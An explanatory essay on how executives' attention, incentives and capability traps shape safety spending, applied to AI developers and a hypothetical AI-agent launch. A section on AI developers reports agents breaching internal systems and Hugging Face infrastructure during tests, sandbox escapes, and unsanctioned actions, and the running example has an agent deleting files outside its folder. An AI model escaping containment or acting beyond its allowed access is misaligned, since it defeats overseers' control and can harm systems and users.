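# How executives' attention shapes safety priorities in technology firms

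## Why leaders' attention matters for safety

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff that he had given up direct oversight of its safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, on supply chains and on "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leading figures (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), put its staff at roughly 4,500 that month. Changing who oversees the safety and security teams does not by itself add or remove staff, but does it change which risks get people, money and computing power?

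Researchers have studied versions of this question in organisations since the 1940s. They start from the observation that senior managers can deal with only a few issues at a time, and many hold that those issues tend to get the resources. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) turned this idea into a theory of how firms behave. It defines attention as decision-makers noticing and interpreting an issue and spending time and effort on it. An executive who reads a safety report, decides that it describes a threat, and spends a week on the response has therefore given it far more attention than one who receives the report and files it.

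### Simon on scarce attention

The idea goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he rejected economic theory's assumption that decision-makers know every option and can work out its consequences. He argued that real administrators see only some of the options, foresee only some of the consequences, and have only a rough idea of how they will value them. What they see depends a good deal on their position in the organisation. On Ocasio's reading of Simon, an organisation shapes decisions largely by arranging what reaches its administrators, so that they attend to some aspects of a situation and ignore others. Simon called the things that steer attention in this way "attention-directors".

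In 1971 Simon restated the point in terms of supply and demand, in an essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He compared information to rabbits, which eat more lettuce as they multiply. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the reader, and Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when they worked out what a newspaper cost them.

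A new department or computer system in a firm therefore saves attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the same essay, describes the two ways Simon thought it could do this. It can store material that other people would otherwise have to receive, or condense that material so it takes less time to read. Simon thought designers should begin by asking how much information a system will keep away from everyone else, though they usually begin with what it will supply. Early management information systems were not designed this way, and they flooded executives with trivial data until the executives learned to ignore the systems.

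A safety team that sends the chief executive longer and more frequent reports may get less attention than before. Any summary short enough for a chief executive to read leaves out nearly everything. Someone has to choose what to include, and that choice can determine whether the firm's top leaders ever consider a hazard.

Organisations partly escape this limit because they can do many things at once. One department runs the payroll while another repairs the servers, and neither needs the chief executive. Simon observed that governments handle routine business such as fire protection and refuse collection in parallel. But he noted that important new policies need the attention of the people at the top, who can take up only one or a few at a time, so the rest have to wait even if they are urgent.

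The commentary in *Information and Attention* advises project teams to question the habit of "engaging senior leadership". If the people closest to a problem have the responsibility and the means to solve it, and know when to call for help, leaders can spend their time elsewhere. By this reasoning, a chief executive might even improve safety by handing it to a capable deputy who has more time for it. The deputy can run a testing programme, but one who controls only the safety budget cannot decide to ship a product a month late or to use half of another division's computers for safety tests. Those decisions have to go to someone with authority over both safety and the affected divisions.

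### Why safety is a hard case

A firm that neglects safety can avoid accidents through luck, so its record can look the same as that of a firm whose safety work succeeds. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic failure each year, and an executive doubles it to 2 per cent by cutting maintenance. That executive still has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing a five-year term with a clean record, compared with about 95 per cent for a more careful executive who kept the risk at 1 per cent. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of which executive ran the safer system, and a board that judges them by results will usually rate them equally.

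Organisations also find it harder to learn about rare failures, because managers mostly adjust to consequences they have seen for themselves, and few have seen a disaster. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues studied owners of property in low-lying areas and found that decisions to buy flood insurance depended much more on personal experience of floods than on objective facts about the risk. Delay adds to the problem, because the firm pays for an inspection or a redesign this quarter, while the failure it prevents might have come ten years later, under different management.

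Sales and user numbers can arrive every morning, and a rival's launch calls for a response by a particular date. An executive who changes a price can often see the effect within days. Leaders with a few hours to spare in a week are therefore much more likely to spend them on product news than on a risk that has never materialised.

Some hazards, though, produce a steady flow of events that managers can count, and confusion between these and the rarer kind has done real damage. The clearest statement of the difference comes from the oil industry. On 23 March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up an independent panel under the former Secretary of State James Baker to examine how it oversaw safety at its five American refineries.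 Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, separated two kinds of hazard:

- **Personal safety** is the protection of individual workers from common injuries. A worker who slips on a wet floor and breaks a wrist has had a personal safety accident, and such accidents mostly hurt one person at a time.
- **Process safety** is the prevention of rare, large failures of a technical system, such as the release of dangerous material or an explosion. Texas City was a process safety accident. Failures of this kind can kill many people at once, including people who live near the plant.

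Process safety also requires different work from preventing personal injuries. It depends on sound engineering, inspection and upkeep of equipment, and working alarms, and neglect of any of these can go unnoticed for years. Baker and colleagues found that BP had reduced personal injuries and mistook this improvement for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. BP's leaders were paying attention to safety, but their injury figures were a poor guide to the risk of explosions. The panel also warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after a long period without a process accident.

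### What safety means at software companies and AI developers

Few software companies run equipment that can explode, and their safety problems mostly affect people outside the firm. Some are security problems, in which intruders get into the company's products or its customers' data. Others are harms to users, such as fraud or bullying on a social network, or a feed that keeps showing a depressed teenager material about self-harm. The refineries' distinction between injuries and hidden hazards applies only loosely here, but it is useful. Moderators can count abusive posts each day, as a plant counts injuries. A flaw deep in a widely used program is more like corrosion inside a pipe, because it may cause no harm for years and then simultaneously expose every customer who runs the program.

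Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They have the same problems as any software firm, plus others such as misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, for example by attacking a computer network or designing a pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that researchers at Stanford used AI to create a synthetic virus. People who work on misuse worry that someone hostile could do the same.

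Models may also act against their instructions even when no user intends harm. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, breached the company's internal systems during testing and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from sandboxes, the closed-off environments where developers test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Such incidents make the risk somewhat more visible than a refinery's corroding pipe, because developers who look for them can find and count them. How well the count predicts a much larger failure is unknown, and BP's experience with injury rates is a reason for caution.

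Security is also a safety matter at these firms, because a thief who copies a trained model gets its abilities and can strip out its safeguards. OpenAI groups its safeguards under monitoring (watching what models do), alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) and security. It says its standards for all three must stay ahead of the risks as its models become more capable. It applies these standards to developing and testing models inside the company as well as to releasing them. A developer can therefore have a serious safety problem with a product that no customer has seen yet.

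All of this work draws on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models. Compute is expensive, and even the largest developers do not have enough for everything they want to do. In the same month that Altman changed duties, OpenAI decided to close its consumer video app, Sora, to free capacity for its next model and other priorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Employees had complained that the app was a drag on the company's computing resources, and the closure led Walt Disney, its partner on the app, to abandon a planned $1 billion investment, as The Information reported.

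Safety researchers also compete for compute. They need it to test a model for dangerous abilities, to study how training changes its behaviour, and to run the systems that monitor it. Sometimes they also need other people to stop work. OpenAI has described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) while its staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. An AI developer's safety budget therefore has to include processor hours and delays as well as salaries, and an outsider who sees only the number of safety staff will miss much of it.

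### The incentive account

A simpler explanation of what firms spend on safety, the incentive account, does not depend on how executives divide their attention. Boards and shareholders reward executives for growth, competitors take customers from a firm that ships late, and the law makes a firm pay for only part of the harm it causes. A sensible management will therefore spend on safety only until another dollar would save the firm less than a dollar in expected losses, even if the public would gain from more. On this account, executives attend to whatever their pay and their rivals make important, and a chief executive who turns from safety to fundraising is responding to the same pressures that had already set the safety budget. The reasoning has the form of what Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described as the classical theory, in which the environment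 and an assumption of perfect rationality together fully determine behaviour. The incentive account needs few facts about any particular firm, and it explains why competitors with very different leaders so often make the same compromises. If it is right, a reformer should work on liability, regulation and pay, and should expect little from a new reporting line.

Simon, an opponent of the classical theory, thought it left out most of what goes on inside a firm. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) stresses his complaint that economists leave out the arrangements among people through which an organisation reaches its decisions. That complaint does not refute the incentive account, since a theory can omit a great deal and still predict well. The two explanations also overlap. *Attention and Organizations*, a review of the research by Jonaityte and Warglien, lists incentives among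 the mechanisms that guide attention inside firms, along with control systems, communication and corporate governance. A bonus for growth, for example, may work by keeping an executive's attention on growth. The accounts differ on whether attention has any effect of its own once pay, competition and liability are the same.

Broad facts about an industry seldom show whether its leaders' safety decisions reflect their incentives or their attention. Simon pointed out that economists had long taken downward-sloping demand curves, the tendency of people to buy less as prices rise, as support for perfect rationality, although many cruder rules of behaviour would produce the same slope. Similarly, low safety spending in a fiercely competitive industry could come from leaders who respond exactly to their incentives or from leaders who never considered the risk. To tell these explanations apart, a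 researcher needs firms with similar incentives whose leaders attend to different things, or a single firm where attention shifted but incentives did not. Otherwise, the researcher has to examine the decision itself and establish who received the warning, what else was on the agenda that day, and what the recipients did next.

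## How a firm distributes attention

To explain why a warning failed to change a decision, an investigator needs to know how warnings, agendas and people come together inside a firm. Ocasio offered an account of this in 1997, arguing centrally that a firm's behaviour results from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. He based this claim on three principles, one each about the individual, the situation and the organisation.

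### Three principles

The principle of *focus of attention* restates Simon's point about scarce attention in terms of issues and answers. What decision-makers do depends on the few of each that they focus on. Issues are the problems, opportunities and threats that a firm recognises. Answers are the responses it has available, such as a procedure, a project or a proposal. Ocasio considered this narrow focus partly useful, because people act faster and more accurately on whatever they concentrate on. He also recognised that habitual actions need little attention. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and an executive who has approved forty launches may approve the next one in much the same way.

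*Situated attention* means that what people focus on depends more on their situation than on their characters. Ocasio cited as evidence field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People in parks and parking garages littered less where the ground was clean, and even less where there was already a single piece of litter. They also littered less after watching a stranger drop litter in an otherwise clean place. If they had been imitating the stranger, they would have littered more, so the researchers concluded that one visible lapse had drawn people's attention to the rule against littering. Executives work in very different settings, however, and Ocasio offered no comparable experiment on them.

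The *structural distribution of attention* is the idea that a firm largely determines which situations its people face. Its rules, resources and relationships bring particular issues, answers and people into particular meetings and procedures. Ocasio drew on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which crew members with different equipment each do part of the calculation. Knowledge in a firm is similarly scattered, so a tester may have serious doubts about a product while nobody with the power to delay it has considered them.

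### The six components

Ocasio combined these principles in a model with six components:

- The environment of decision is everything inside and outside the firm that could bear on a decision, including competitors, laws, technology and the results of the firm's own past actions.
- Issues and answers come from a stock that the firm has built up, largely from problems and opportunities that it or others have met before.
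- Channels are the concrete settings in which decision-makers meet an issue, such as a meeting, a report or a budget request.
- Attention structures are the rules, people, positions and resources that decide which issues enter which channels and how much they count there.
- Decision-makers are the people who actually take part in a channel.
- Organisational moves are the firm's actions and its plans for action. A committee that adopts a plan has made a move even if nobody ever carries the plan out.

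A channel has three dimensions, which Ocasio took from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In a committee meeting, the spatial dimension includes the location, the seating and the documents on the table. Members are more likely to think about production problems when they meet in a factory than at headquarters. The temporal dimension covers the length of the meeting, the deadline for a response and how soon the meeting follows others. The procedural dimension covers the agenda, the voting rules and the customs about who may raise which issues.

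Ocasio divided attention structures into four regulators, including rules of the game, structural positions and resources. The *rules of the game* are the formal and informal principles, including incentives, that people follow to get work done and to earn status and rewards. He thought such a rule explained why Microsoft responded so quickly to Netscape's early lead in internet software: Bill Gates believed that the company's biggest challenge was to be the first to exploit each shift in the dominant technology. *Structural positions* are roles, such as head of sales, that give their holders particular duties and interests. *Resources* are the people, equipment, technology and money that the firm can use.

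*Players* are people or groups with enough influence to direct other people's attention. The chief executive is usually one, but major customers, investors, unions and the business press can be too. Players can influence meetings they don't attend. For example, the members of a board's pay committee make its decisions without the chief executive present, but the chief executive's influence over the board may still shape what they discuss.

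### A launch and a failed test

Suppose a company that sells an AI agent for office work holds an executive meeting every Monday from nine to ten. The chief executive chairs it, and the heads of product, sales, finance, engineering and legal attend. The company plans to release a new version of the agent in eight days. On Friday night, in one of 400 test runs, the agent deleted files outside its assigned folder. Engineers repeated the test three times over the weekend and the agent behaved properly each time, so nobody knows what went wrong. Monday's agenda allots 40 minutes to the launch and five minutes to "test status", the last item.

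Ocasio's model connects its components through twelve mechanisms. He numbered them in the order he introduced the components, which only roughly matches the order of events. He treated mechanisms 1b, 1c and 6 as additions to the core model.

Mechanism 1a covers the stimuli that reach the meeting. A rival released a similar product on Thursday, a large customer wants a delivery date, and the test log shows one failure and 399 successes. Under 1b, the surrounding culture supplies the categories people use to sort these stimuli. Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it fails now and then for no apparent reason, and they usually rerun it. This label makes the deletion look familiar. Under 1c, the environment also shapes the firm's own rules, resources and relationships. For example, investors who want growth helped choose the chief executive.

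Issues and answers also take physical form (mechanism 2). The launch appears in a countdown on the office wall, a set of slides and a draft press release, while the failure appears in one line of a log. The channel's three dimensions then make some issues easier to notice than others (mechanism 3). The slides are on the screen and the launch date is close, but the failure comes up at five to ten, when people are gathering their things.

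The attention structures work in three ways. They set the value of each issue (4a). These values differ across the firm, so a failure that alarms the testers may barely interest the sales department. The structures also route decisions into channels (4b). This company sends failed tests to a weekly engineering meeting and launch decisions to the executives, who therefore receive only a summary of the failure. Finally, the structures give people interests and identities (4c). The head of engineering promised the launch date and takes pride in meeting deadlines.

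Who takes part also matters (5a), and the tester who saw the deletion is absent. The executives use all this to construct the situation they respond to, a process Ocasio calls enactment (5b). They treat the launch as the issue and the deletion as a flaky test. They approve the launch and ask engineering to monitor the problem (5c). That decision becomes part of next week's environment (6). By then the company has announced the date, and a delay would mean breaking a public promise.

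### Changing one regulator at a time

Ocasio stressed that the four regulators interact, so changing one alone is artificial, but it shows what each contributes.

A different rule could change what the executives attend to. They had assumed that a launch goes ahead unless someone can show a serious fault. If a written rule instead prohibited any launch after an unexplained loss of data, the failure would block the item they most want to settle, and the head of product would have the strongest reason of anyone in the room to find the cause. They would postpone the launch. The rule would work only as long as they could not avoid it by simply declaring the failure explained.

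In another version of the example, the firm keeps the old rule but changes a player, the chief executive. The new chief executive, who lost customers' data in an earlier job, notices the word "anomaly" in the summary, asks what the agent deleted and sends for the tester. The product still goes out on time, but with its ability to delete files switched off.

In another version, the original chief executive returns, and the head of testing gets a seat at the meeting and reports directly to the chair. The head of testing has not promised anyone a date and knows that the weekend's work proved little. If a fault occurs once in 400 runs, three reruns will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time. After hearing this, the executives delay the launch by a week. They could still have gone ahead, because the head of testing brings information and a different interest to the meeting but has no power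 to stop the launch.

In the final case, the rules, players and positions stay the same, but the company has enough spare compute to repeat the test 1,200 times by Wednesday. Nobody had proposed this before because it would have held up other work. Now it is an obvious answer, and the executives approve the launch on condition that every run is clean. A fault that occurs once in 400 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Ocasio expected resources to influence decisions this way, because he thought decision-makers favour answers that the firm's existing resources already support.

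The test log is identical in every version, but the four changes are not equally strong evidence against the incentive account. With spare compute, an investigation takes less away from other work, so any sensible management would investigate more. A strict rule backed by penalties is itself an incentive. The new chief executive and the new seat for testing are stronger evidence because attention shifts while the company's rivals, its legal liability and everyone's pay stay the same.

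### Revisions since 1997

Other meetings feed the executives' meeting, and researchers soon began to study the links between them. *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2005) describes strategy-making as a network of operational and governance channels, some more tightly connected than others. The engineers' weekly meeting is an operational channel, and the executives' meeting and the board are governance channels. Where the connection is loose, engineers can argue about a deletion for two hours and send the executives one line about it. Ocasio and Joseph also saw strategy as fragmented and contested, with changes of direction starting from below as well as from the top.

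*The attention-based view* (Brielmaier and Friesl, 2022) reviews 173 articles that build on the theory, including two by Ocasio and Joseph on General Electric. One found that successive chief executives had designed governance channels to advance their own agendas. The other, which covered 1951 to 2001, found that the company adapted well because its channels let each business specialise while bringing different levels and functions together. At Nokia, by contrast, Vuori and Huy found that top managers feared outside threats and put pressure on middle managers, who became afraid of their superiors and stopped speaking openly to them.

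In *Attention to Attention* (2011), Ocasio argued that researchers had been using one word for several things. Borrowing from neuroscience, he distinguished three varieties:

- Attentional perspective is the outlook that people bring with them, such as a habit of seeing every week in terms of the next launch.
- Attentional engagement is the deliberate, sustained effort that people put into working on a problem.
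- Attentional selection is the outcome, the issue that actually gets attention.

This distinction is useful for safety because executives can select a hazard for attention without engaging with it. The executives who spent five minutes on the deletion selected it, but nobody examined it long enough to find the cause.

Ocasio later criticised the theory more sharply. In *Communication and attention dynamics*, Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara (2018) objected that researchers had treated channels as "pipes and prisms" for information, and that the theory took power as fixed and explained large changes poorly. They wanted more study of what people say to each other, including their vocabulary, because people are more likely to notice things they have a word for. An executive may respond differently to the same log entry if it is described as "data loss" rather than an "anomaly".

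*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), the most recent review, introduced eight new papers. One describes how people at the telecommunications company Ericsson revived old channels and improvised new ones after a restructuring disrupted them. Another, by Kudesia and Lang, draws on 80 case studies of 42 crises and distinguishes three qualities of attention: stability (staying with an issue), vividness (understanding it in detail) and coherence (different people attending to it in a compatible way).

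Joseph and colleagues also rejected the idea that a firm has a fixed quantity of attention, because a firm can spread its work over more people and channels. They asked whether generative AI might remove the limits, and the Academy of Management scheduled a symposium on the same question for August 2026. AI could read every test log and summarise each failure, but Simon's bottleneck would remain as long as the same six people had an hour to decide.

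Despite this activity, scholars have done little to test the middle of the model. Brielmaier and Friesl concluded that the theory had become a "passe-partout", or master key, which let scholars use the parts they liked and ignore the rest. Many had studied how the make-up of a board or top team relates to a firm's results, but very few had studied how attention shifts in a particular meeting, although Ocasio had presented this as a central contribution of the theory. The launch example therefore depends mainly on the mechanisms with the least evidence.

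### Can the theory be wrong?

The main objection to Ocasio's theory is that it can explain any outcome once the outcome is known. Suppose the company gave its head of testing a seat and launched on time anyway. One could answer that the rules still favoured launches, that the head of sales had more influence, or that the agenda left too little time. The theory could explain a delay just as well. Ocasio wrote that inertia, misguided change and successful adaptation could all result from the processes he described. He regarded this breadth as an advantage over theories that could explain only stability or only change, but he called the model's complexity "both a virtue and a weakness" and did not claim to have a fully developed theory. He also wrote that "failures of adaptation are failures of enactment", a claim that comes close to being true by definition.

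A later comparison of Apple and Motorola, in *The Attention-Based View of Great Strategies* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2018), has the same difficulty. Ocasio and Joseph observed that both companies began with similar ideas about connecting phones, computers and the internet, and argued that Apple succeeded with the iPhone because it stayed focused while Motorola's divisions pursued separate agendas. But Apple had several competing internal projects before the iPhone emerged, and if the phone had failed, a historian could easily have cited them as proof that the company lacked focus.

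The Motorola half of the story also fits the incentive explanation. Motorola sold its phones to network operators, and its managers feared that these customers would object to a phone that bypassed their networks by connecting through a home set-top box. The managers seem to have understood the idea well, and they had a commercial reason to resist it.

Incentives are a wider problem for Ocasio's theory because it includes them among the rules of the game. If a bonus changes a decision, the theory can count that as a success, so the result can't favour incentives as a rival explanation. Jonaityte and Warglien were surprised that researchers on organisational attention had given incentives so little attention, and showed how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Workers who are evaluated at long intervals often make most of their effort just before the evaluation. They may be calculating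 when effort will be rewarded, or the approaching date may simply have caught their attention.

The theory's defenders reply that critics expect the wrong thing of it. Joseph and colleagues, who include Ocasio, describe it as "not a closed research paradigm, but a programmatic theoretical approach". On this view, researchers use the theory to decide which causes to study, then form narrower hypotheses that evidence could disprove. Mack and colleagues tested such a hypothesis on American banks before and during the mortgage crisis. They examined transcripts of earnings calls from 2002 to 2010 to see how steadily managers had focused, and found that banks with high and consistent engagement were more likely to cut their exposure to real estate loans.

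That is a fair defence of the research programme, but if no single result counts against the general theory, none can do much to support it either. Anyone who applies the theory to safety therefore has to rely on the narrower hypotheses. Research on these has not yet built up a substantial body of findings, and Jonaityte and Warglien report that Ocasio himself lamented the lack of cumulative work.

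A refutable version of Ocasio's theory would first have to measure attention separately from the decision it is supposed to explain. Researchers have mostly used letters to shareholders and, less often, the minutes of board meetings. Shareholder letters contain what a company wants investors to read, and may be a poor guide to how its executives spent their time. The time each topic gets on the agenda, the number of questions asked about it and the list of people who received a report would be closer to what Ocasio meant by attention, provided that someone records them before the outcome of the decision is known.

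The hypothesis would also have to specify which regulator or channel changes, whose attention should shift, and the direction and timing of the effect, and it would have to rule out other causes. Brielmaier and Friesl illustrate this last problem with the finding that firms with a chief sustainability officer do better on social responsibility. The officer may have drawn colleagues' attention to it, or a firm that already cared about it may have both created the post and improved its record. If safety improved at a firm with a new head of safety, either explanation could apply.

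A company with forty product teams could test the attention-based view by randomly choosing half of them to discuss unexplained test failures first in their launch meetings for a year, while the other half discuss them last. Pay, deadlines and the power to stop a launch would stay the same for everyone. The view predicts that the first group will spend longer on failures and will delay or restrict more launches. If the first group spends twice as long on failures as the second but launches just as often and on the same terms, attention was not determining launch decisions, and the incentive account becomes much more plausible for that company.

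## How a focus on daily operations becomes a safety budget

Much of what a firm spends on safety depends on small choices that nobody thinks of as budget decisions. A supervisor skips an inspection to finish an order, or an engineer leaves a test unwritten because a release is due. When executives set next year's budget, they see a firm that has apparently managed with fewer inspections and tests. Such choices often favour output, and three models trace this bias to the way firms take up their goals, to pay, and to the delay before neglect does visible damage.

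### One goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) rejected the assumption that a firm simply maximises profit. The people in a firm want different things, and Augier's *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009) points out that some of their goals cannot be measured on a common scale. For example, a firm has no agreed rate at which to trade late deliveries against injuries.

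Cyert and March thought that firms seldom settle these conflicts and instead attend to one goal and then another. In Jonaityte and Warglien's example, a firm under pressure to keep production smooth and satisfy customers deals first with production and then with the customers. Cyert and March called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict", because the goals still clash but nobody has to consider them together. A software company might promise a June launch, then in April adopt a rule that testers must investigate every unexplained failure. Both decisions are reasonable, but the executives have never decided which gives way if the investigations run into July. The engineers will have to decide in June, while managers ask about the launch every morning.

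Managers usually turn their attention to a goal when the firm misses its target for it. They look for a remedy close to the symptom and stop at the first one that seems good enough. If they find nothing there, Cyert and March expected them to turn to the parts of the organisation least able to defend their resources. When a launch is running late, managers may therefore ask the developers for overtime and then take a week from testing.

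Managers rarely look for problems with a goal unless they measure progress on it often. A firm that checks its sales every week and audits its safety once a year has 52 chances a year to notice a problem with sales and one to notice a problem with safety. Counting disasters helps even less, because they are so rare that even a careless firm will meet a target of zero in almost every year. Its managers could sincerely care about safety and still never get a signal to look for a problem.

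Cyert and March are less helpful on where managers will look for solutions. *Where to Search?* (2018) objects that most research has studied firms that missed very broad goals, which give little reason to expect any particular response. A fall in profits might lead one firm to raise prices and another to cut inspections. The theory explains why safety concerns seldom prompt a search better than it explains why searches prompted by other problems end in cuts to safety.

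### When pay rewards only one task

A firm could have a weekly report on safety and still reward its staff only for output. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer wants two things from a worker and can measure only one of them well. In one of their examples, a factory worker has to produce goods and also look after the machine.

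In a simple version of the model, the worker spends *t*₁ hours on output and *t*₂ hours on upkeep. The personal cost of this effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of upkeep is no more tiring than an hour of production. The employer sees a measure of output, *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error, and has no usable measure of upkeep. Pay is

*w* = *αx* + *β*

where *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus for each unit of measured output. Holmström and Milgrom also assumed that people are willing to work up to some limit without a bonus, and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

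An extra hour of production earns the worker *α*, while an extra hour of upkeep takes the same effort and earns nothing. Any positive bonus therefore drives *t*₂ to zero. If the employer could measure both tasks, the worker would divide effort between them only if both paid the same rate. Because the employer can't measure upkeep, its rate has to be zero, so the rate for output must also be zero if the worker is to do both.

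Suppose a worker will do 40 hours a week for a salary, and agrees to spend 30 on output and 10 on upkeep. Beyond 40 hours, the total cost of the extra effort in dollars is the square of the extra hours. The employer then adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of output. The worker adds hours until the effort of one more would cost $20, which happens at 50 hours, and spends all 50 on output because upkeep earns no bonus. Measured output rises by two-thirds and upkeep stops. A manager who sees only the output figures would consider the bonus a great success, because those figures don't show the lost upkeep.

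Holmström and Milgrom proved that if a job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. An employer can also restrict the competing work, or put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another.

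Holmström and Milgrom drew evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. They attributed the difference to ownership. A franchisee gains from the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to maintain it, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might increase sales at the expense of that value.

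This is the best version of the incentive account because it holds even when the worker knows exactly what maintenance the machine needs and the employer sincerely wants it done. The model also explains how a firm can have an excellent written safety policy but do very little safety work. The same reasoning applies to a head of product who has to keep the product safe but whose bonus depends on user growth.

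An employer who understood the model and cared about upkeep would weaken the reward for output. If a hazardous firm pays large output bonuses anyway, its owners may bear too little of the cost of an accident, as the incentive account says. Or the pay committee may never have considered upkeep when it chose the bonus, in which case the cause is a failure of attention one level higher.

Holmström and Milgrom wrote that incentive pay helps "direct the allocation of the agents' attention among their various duties". By "attention" they meant the hours of effort a person assigns among known alternatives, whereas Ocasio's definition also includes noticing an issue in the first place. The two accounts therefore differ on how a worker on a fixed salary will behave. In the multitask model, this worker will accept whatever division of time the employer asks for. If attention has an effect of its own,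 the same worker may still drift towards output, because they see the output figure on the wall every hour but a report on the state of the machine only once a year.

The result also depends on the two tasks competing for time. If upkeep makes production easier, a bonus for output can encourage both. A worker whose machine jams within an hour of being neglected will probably keep it clean. Slow damage is more dangerous because neglected equipment can run for longer than the period the model was meant to cover before it fails. The worker in the model decides only once how to divide their effort, and Holmström and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay periods of a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

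### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001) made that delay central to their explanation in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. They argued that output depends on hours worked and on capability, which is how much each hour produces. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement, and gradually declines when they don't.

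A manager who needs more output this month can ask people to work harder. Once they have no more hours to give, they find the time by skipping maintenance. Output rises immediately, and capability hardly changes at first, so the decision looks good. When the machines later break down more often and output slips, the manager asks for more effort, and people cut maintenance again. Repenning and Sterman called this cycle the capability trap.

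Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, expressed the change in capability as investment less decay. For monthly periods, a simple form is

*K*(next month) = *K* + *pm* − *dK*

Here *K* is capability, *m* is the weekly hours of upkeep, *p* is the gain from each of those hours, and *d* is the share of capability that wears away in a month. The weekly output of a crew with 40 hours a week is *K* × (40 − *m*).

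Suppose the crew starts with a capability of 10 units an hour and spends 10 hours a week on upkeep. Each of those weekly hours adds 0.1 to capability over the month, while 10 per cent of capability wears away, so capability gains 1, loses 1 and stays at 10. Output is 300 units a week. Management then raises the target to 330, and the crew takes the hours it needs from upkeep. The last column of the table shows an identical crew that raises upkeep to 11.6 hours and ignores the target for the time being.

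| Month | Upkeep (hours a week) | Capability (units an hour) | Weekly output | Weekly output with 11.6 hours of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 330 | 284 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 330 | 289 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 330 | 293 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 330 | 296 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.2 | 330 | 300 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.4 | 297 | 303 |
| 7 | 0 | 6.7 | 267 | 305 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 240 | 308 |
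| 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 216 | 310 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 195 | 312 |
| 11 | 0 | 4.4 | 175 | 314 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.9 | 158 | 315 |

For five months, the first crew produces exactly the output management wanted. Only the first two columns of figures show the problem, and a firm that tracks output may not collect them. By month 6, output is below its starting level and the crew has no upkeep left to cut. The target was reasonable, since 11.6 hours of upkeep would eventually support almost 330 units a week. But the second crew's manager would have had to report four months of output below the old level.

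A stronger crew could have met the same target without harm. At a capability of 12, it would need 27.5 hours to make 330 units, leaving 12.5 for upkeep, and its capability would grow. The threshold between growth and decline in this example is a capability of about 11.6. Rahmandad and colleagues found a similar tipping point in simulations of a firm that tried hard to protect its short-term revenue. The firm recovered from a temporary shock of 25 per cent, but a shock of 30 per cent sent it into irreversible decline. So a manager who has survived several small downturns by cutting maintenance has learned very little about what the next cut will do.

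Rahmandad and colleagues built their model partly to explain why many accounting studies find that firms do well after sacrificing some investment to meet earnings targets. Above the tipping point, such cuts do little lasting harm, so a cut in maintenance time does not prove that a firm is in the trap.

Managers whose pressure for output crowds out training often blame their staff for the resulting loss of capability. Suppose they need six more hours of production from each person every week. People find two by taking shorter breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The managers see the extra output but not the lost training, so they conclude that pressure has produced six hours of additional effort, when it has produced two. When capability later declines, they are likely to think that people are slacking again and increase the pressure.

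The closest study of this process, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002), draws on 64 interviews, observation and company records at a components division of an American carmaker. The division's vice-presidents sometimes examined the performance of individual machines. Supervisors answered for their output every day, and one manager recalled that if the goal was 200 units they would pack 200, "never 198, never 202". Supervisors would not stop a machine for preventive maintenance because they might miss the target.

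Repenning and Sterman gave four reasons why production and repair take priority over preventing defects in a factory. Defective parts pile up on the floor, while their cause is hidden inside a machine. Repairs bring quicker and more certain results than prevention. The accounts also show the money tied up in faulty goods, but not the defects that prevention would avoid.

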